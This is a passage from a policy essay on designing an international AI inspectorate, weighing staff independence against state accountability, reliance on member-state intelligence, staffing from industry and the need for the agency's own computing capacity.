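Some evidence suggests that independent staff improve an organization's work. The survey of 49 organizations by Panke and colleagues, described earlier, linked autonomous staff with higher ratings for problem-solving. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), measured performance using five donor governments' assessments of 53 organizations, so his measure does not depend on staff's opinions of themselves. He argues that governments pursuing narrow national interests do more harm than staff pursuing their own interests. He also argues that staff gain real independence from alliances with partners other than national governments and from work too technical for governments to supervise easily, rather than from formal rules alone.

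Lall's later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), follows four health bodies over time. The WHO and UNAIDS lost autonomy and performed worse, while the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund gained autonomy and performed better. Good results may also have earned Gavi and the Global Fund more freedom. These bodies provide services that donors want, whereas an AI inspectorate would restrain some of the governments that paid for it, and those governments might rate it poorly for doing its job.

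Accountability is also a stronger concern for AI than for vaccines. A mistaken pause could delay a developer by months, and nobody elects the director-general. States have good reason to require a council vote for sanctions, findings of non-compliance and pauses beyond the emergency period, even if staff would decide faster. The case for leaving measurement to staff is stronger, because a vote would not make a count of the chips in a building more accurate.

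Even a formally independent staff would still rely on the AI powers for information. The IAEA Statute asks members to share information they judge helpful, so a government can choose what inspectors see. The IAEA's 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work drew on information from more than ten member states. If an AI agency relied on American intelligence about China and Chinese intelligence about the United States, each power could direct suspicion at the other. The treaty should require developers and data centers to report directly to the agency, and inspectors should check any intelligence against those reports.

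The staff would also need people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for American or Chinese companies. Morse and colleagues would bar experts with current ties to industry or government from their main committee but accept former employees. They would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. An inspectorate could use similar limits, pay salaries that compete with developers', and bar American and Chinese citizens from leading inspections in their own countries. It would also need its own computing center to test models. If it rented capacity from American cloud companies, the US government could interrupt the tests, so members should supply the chips before the first compute limits take effect.
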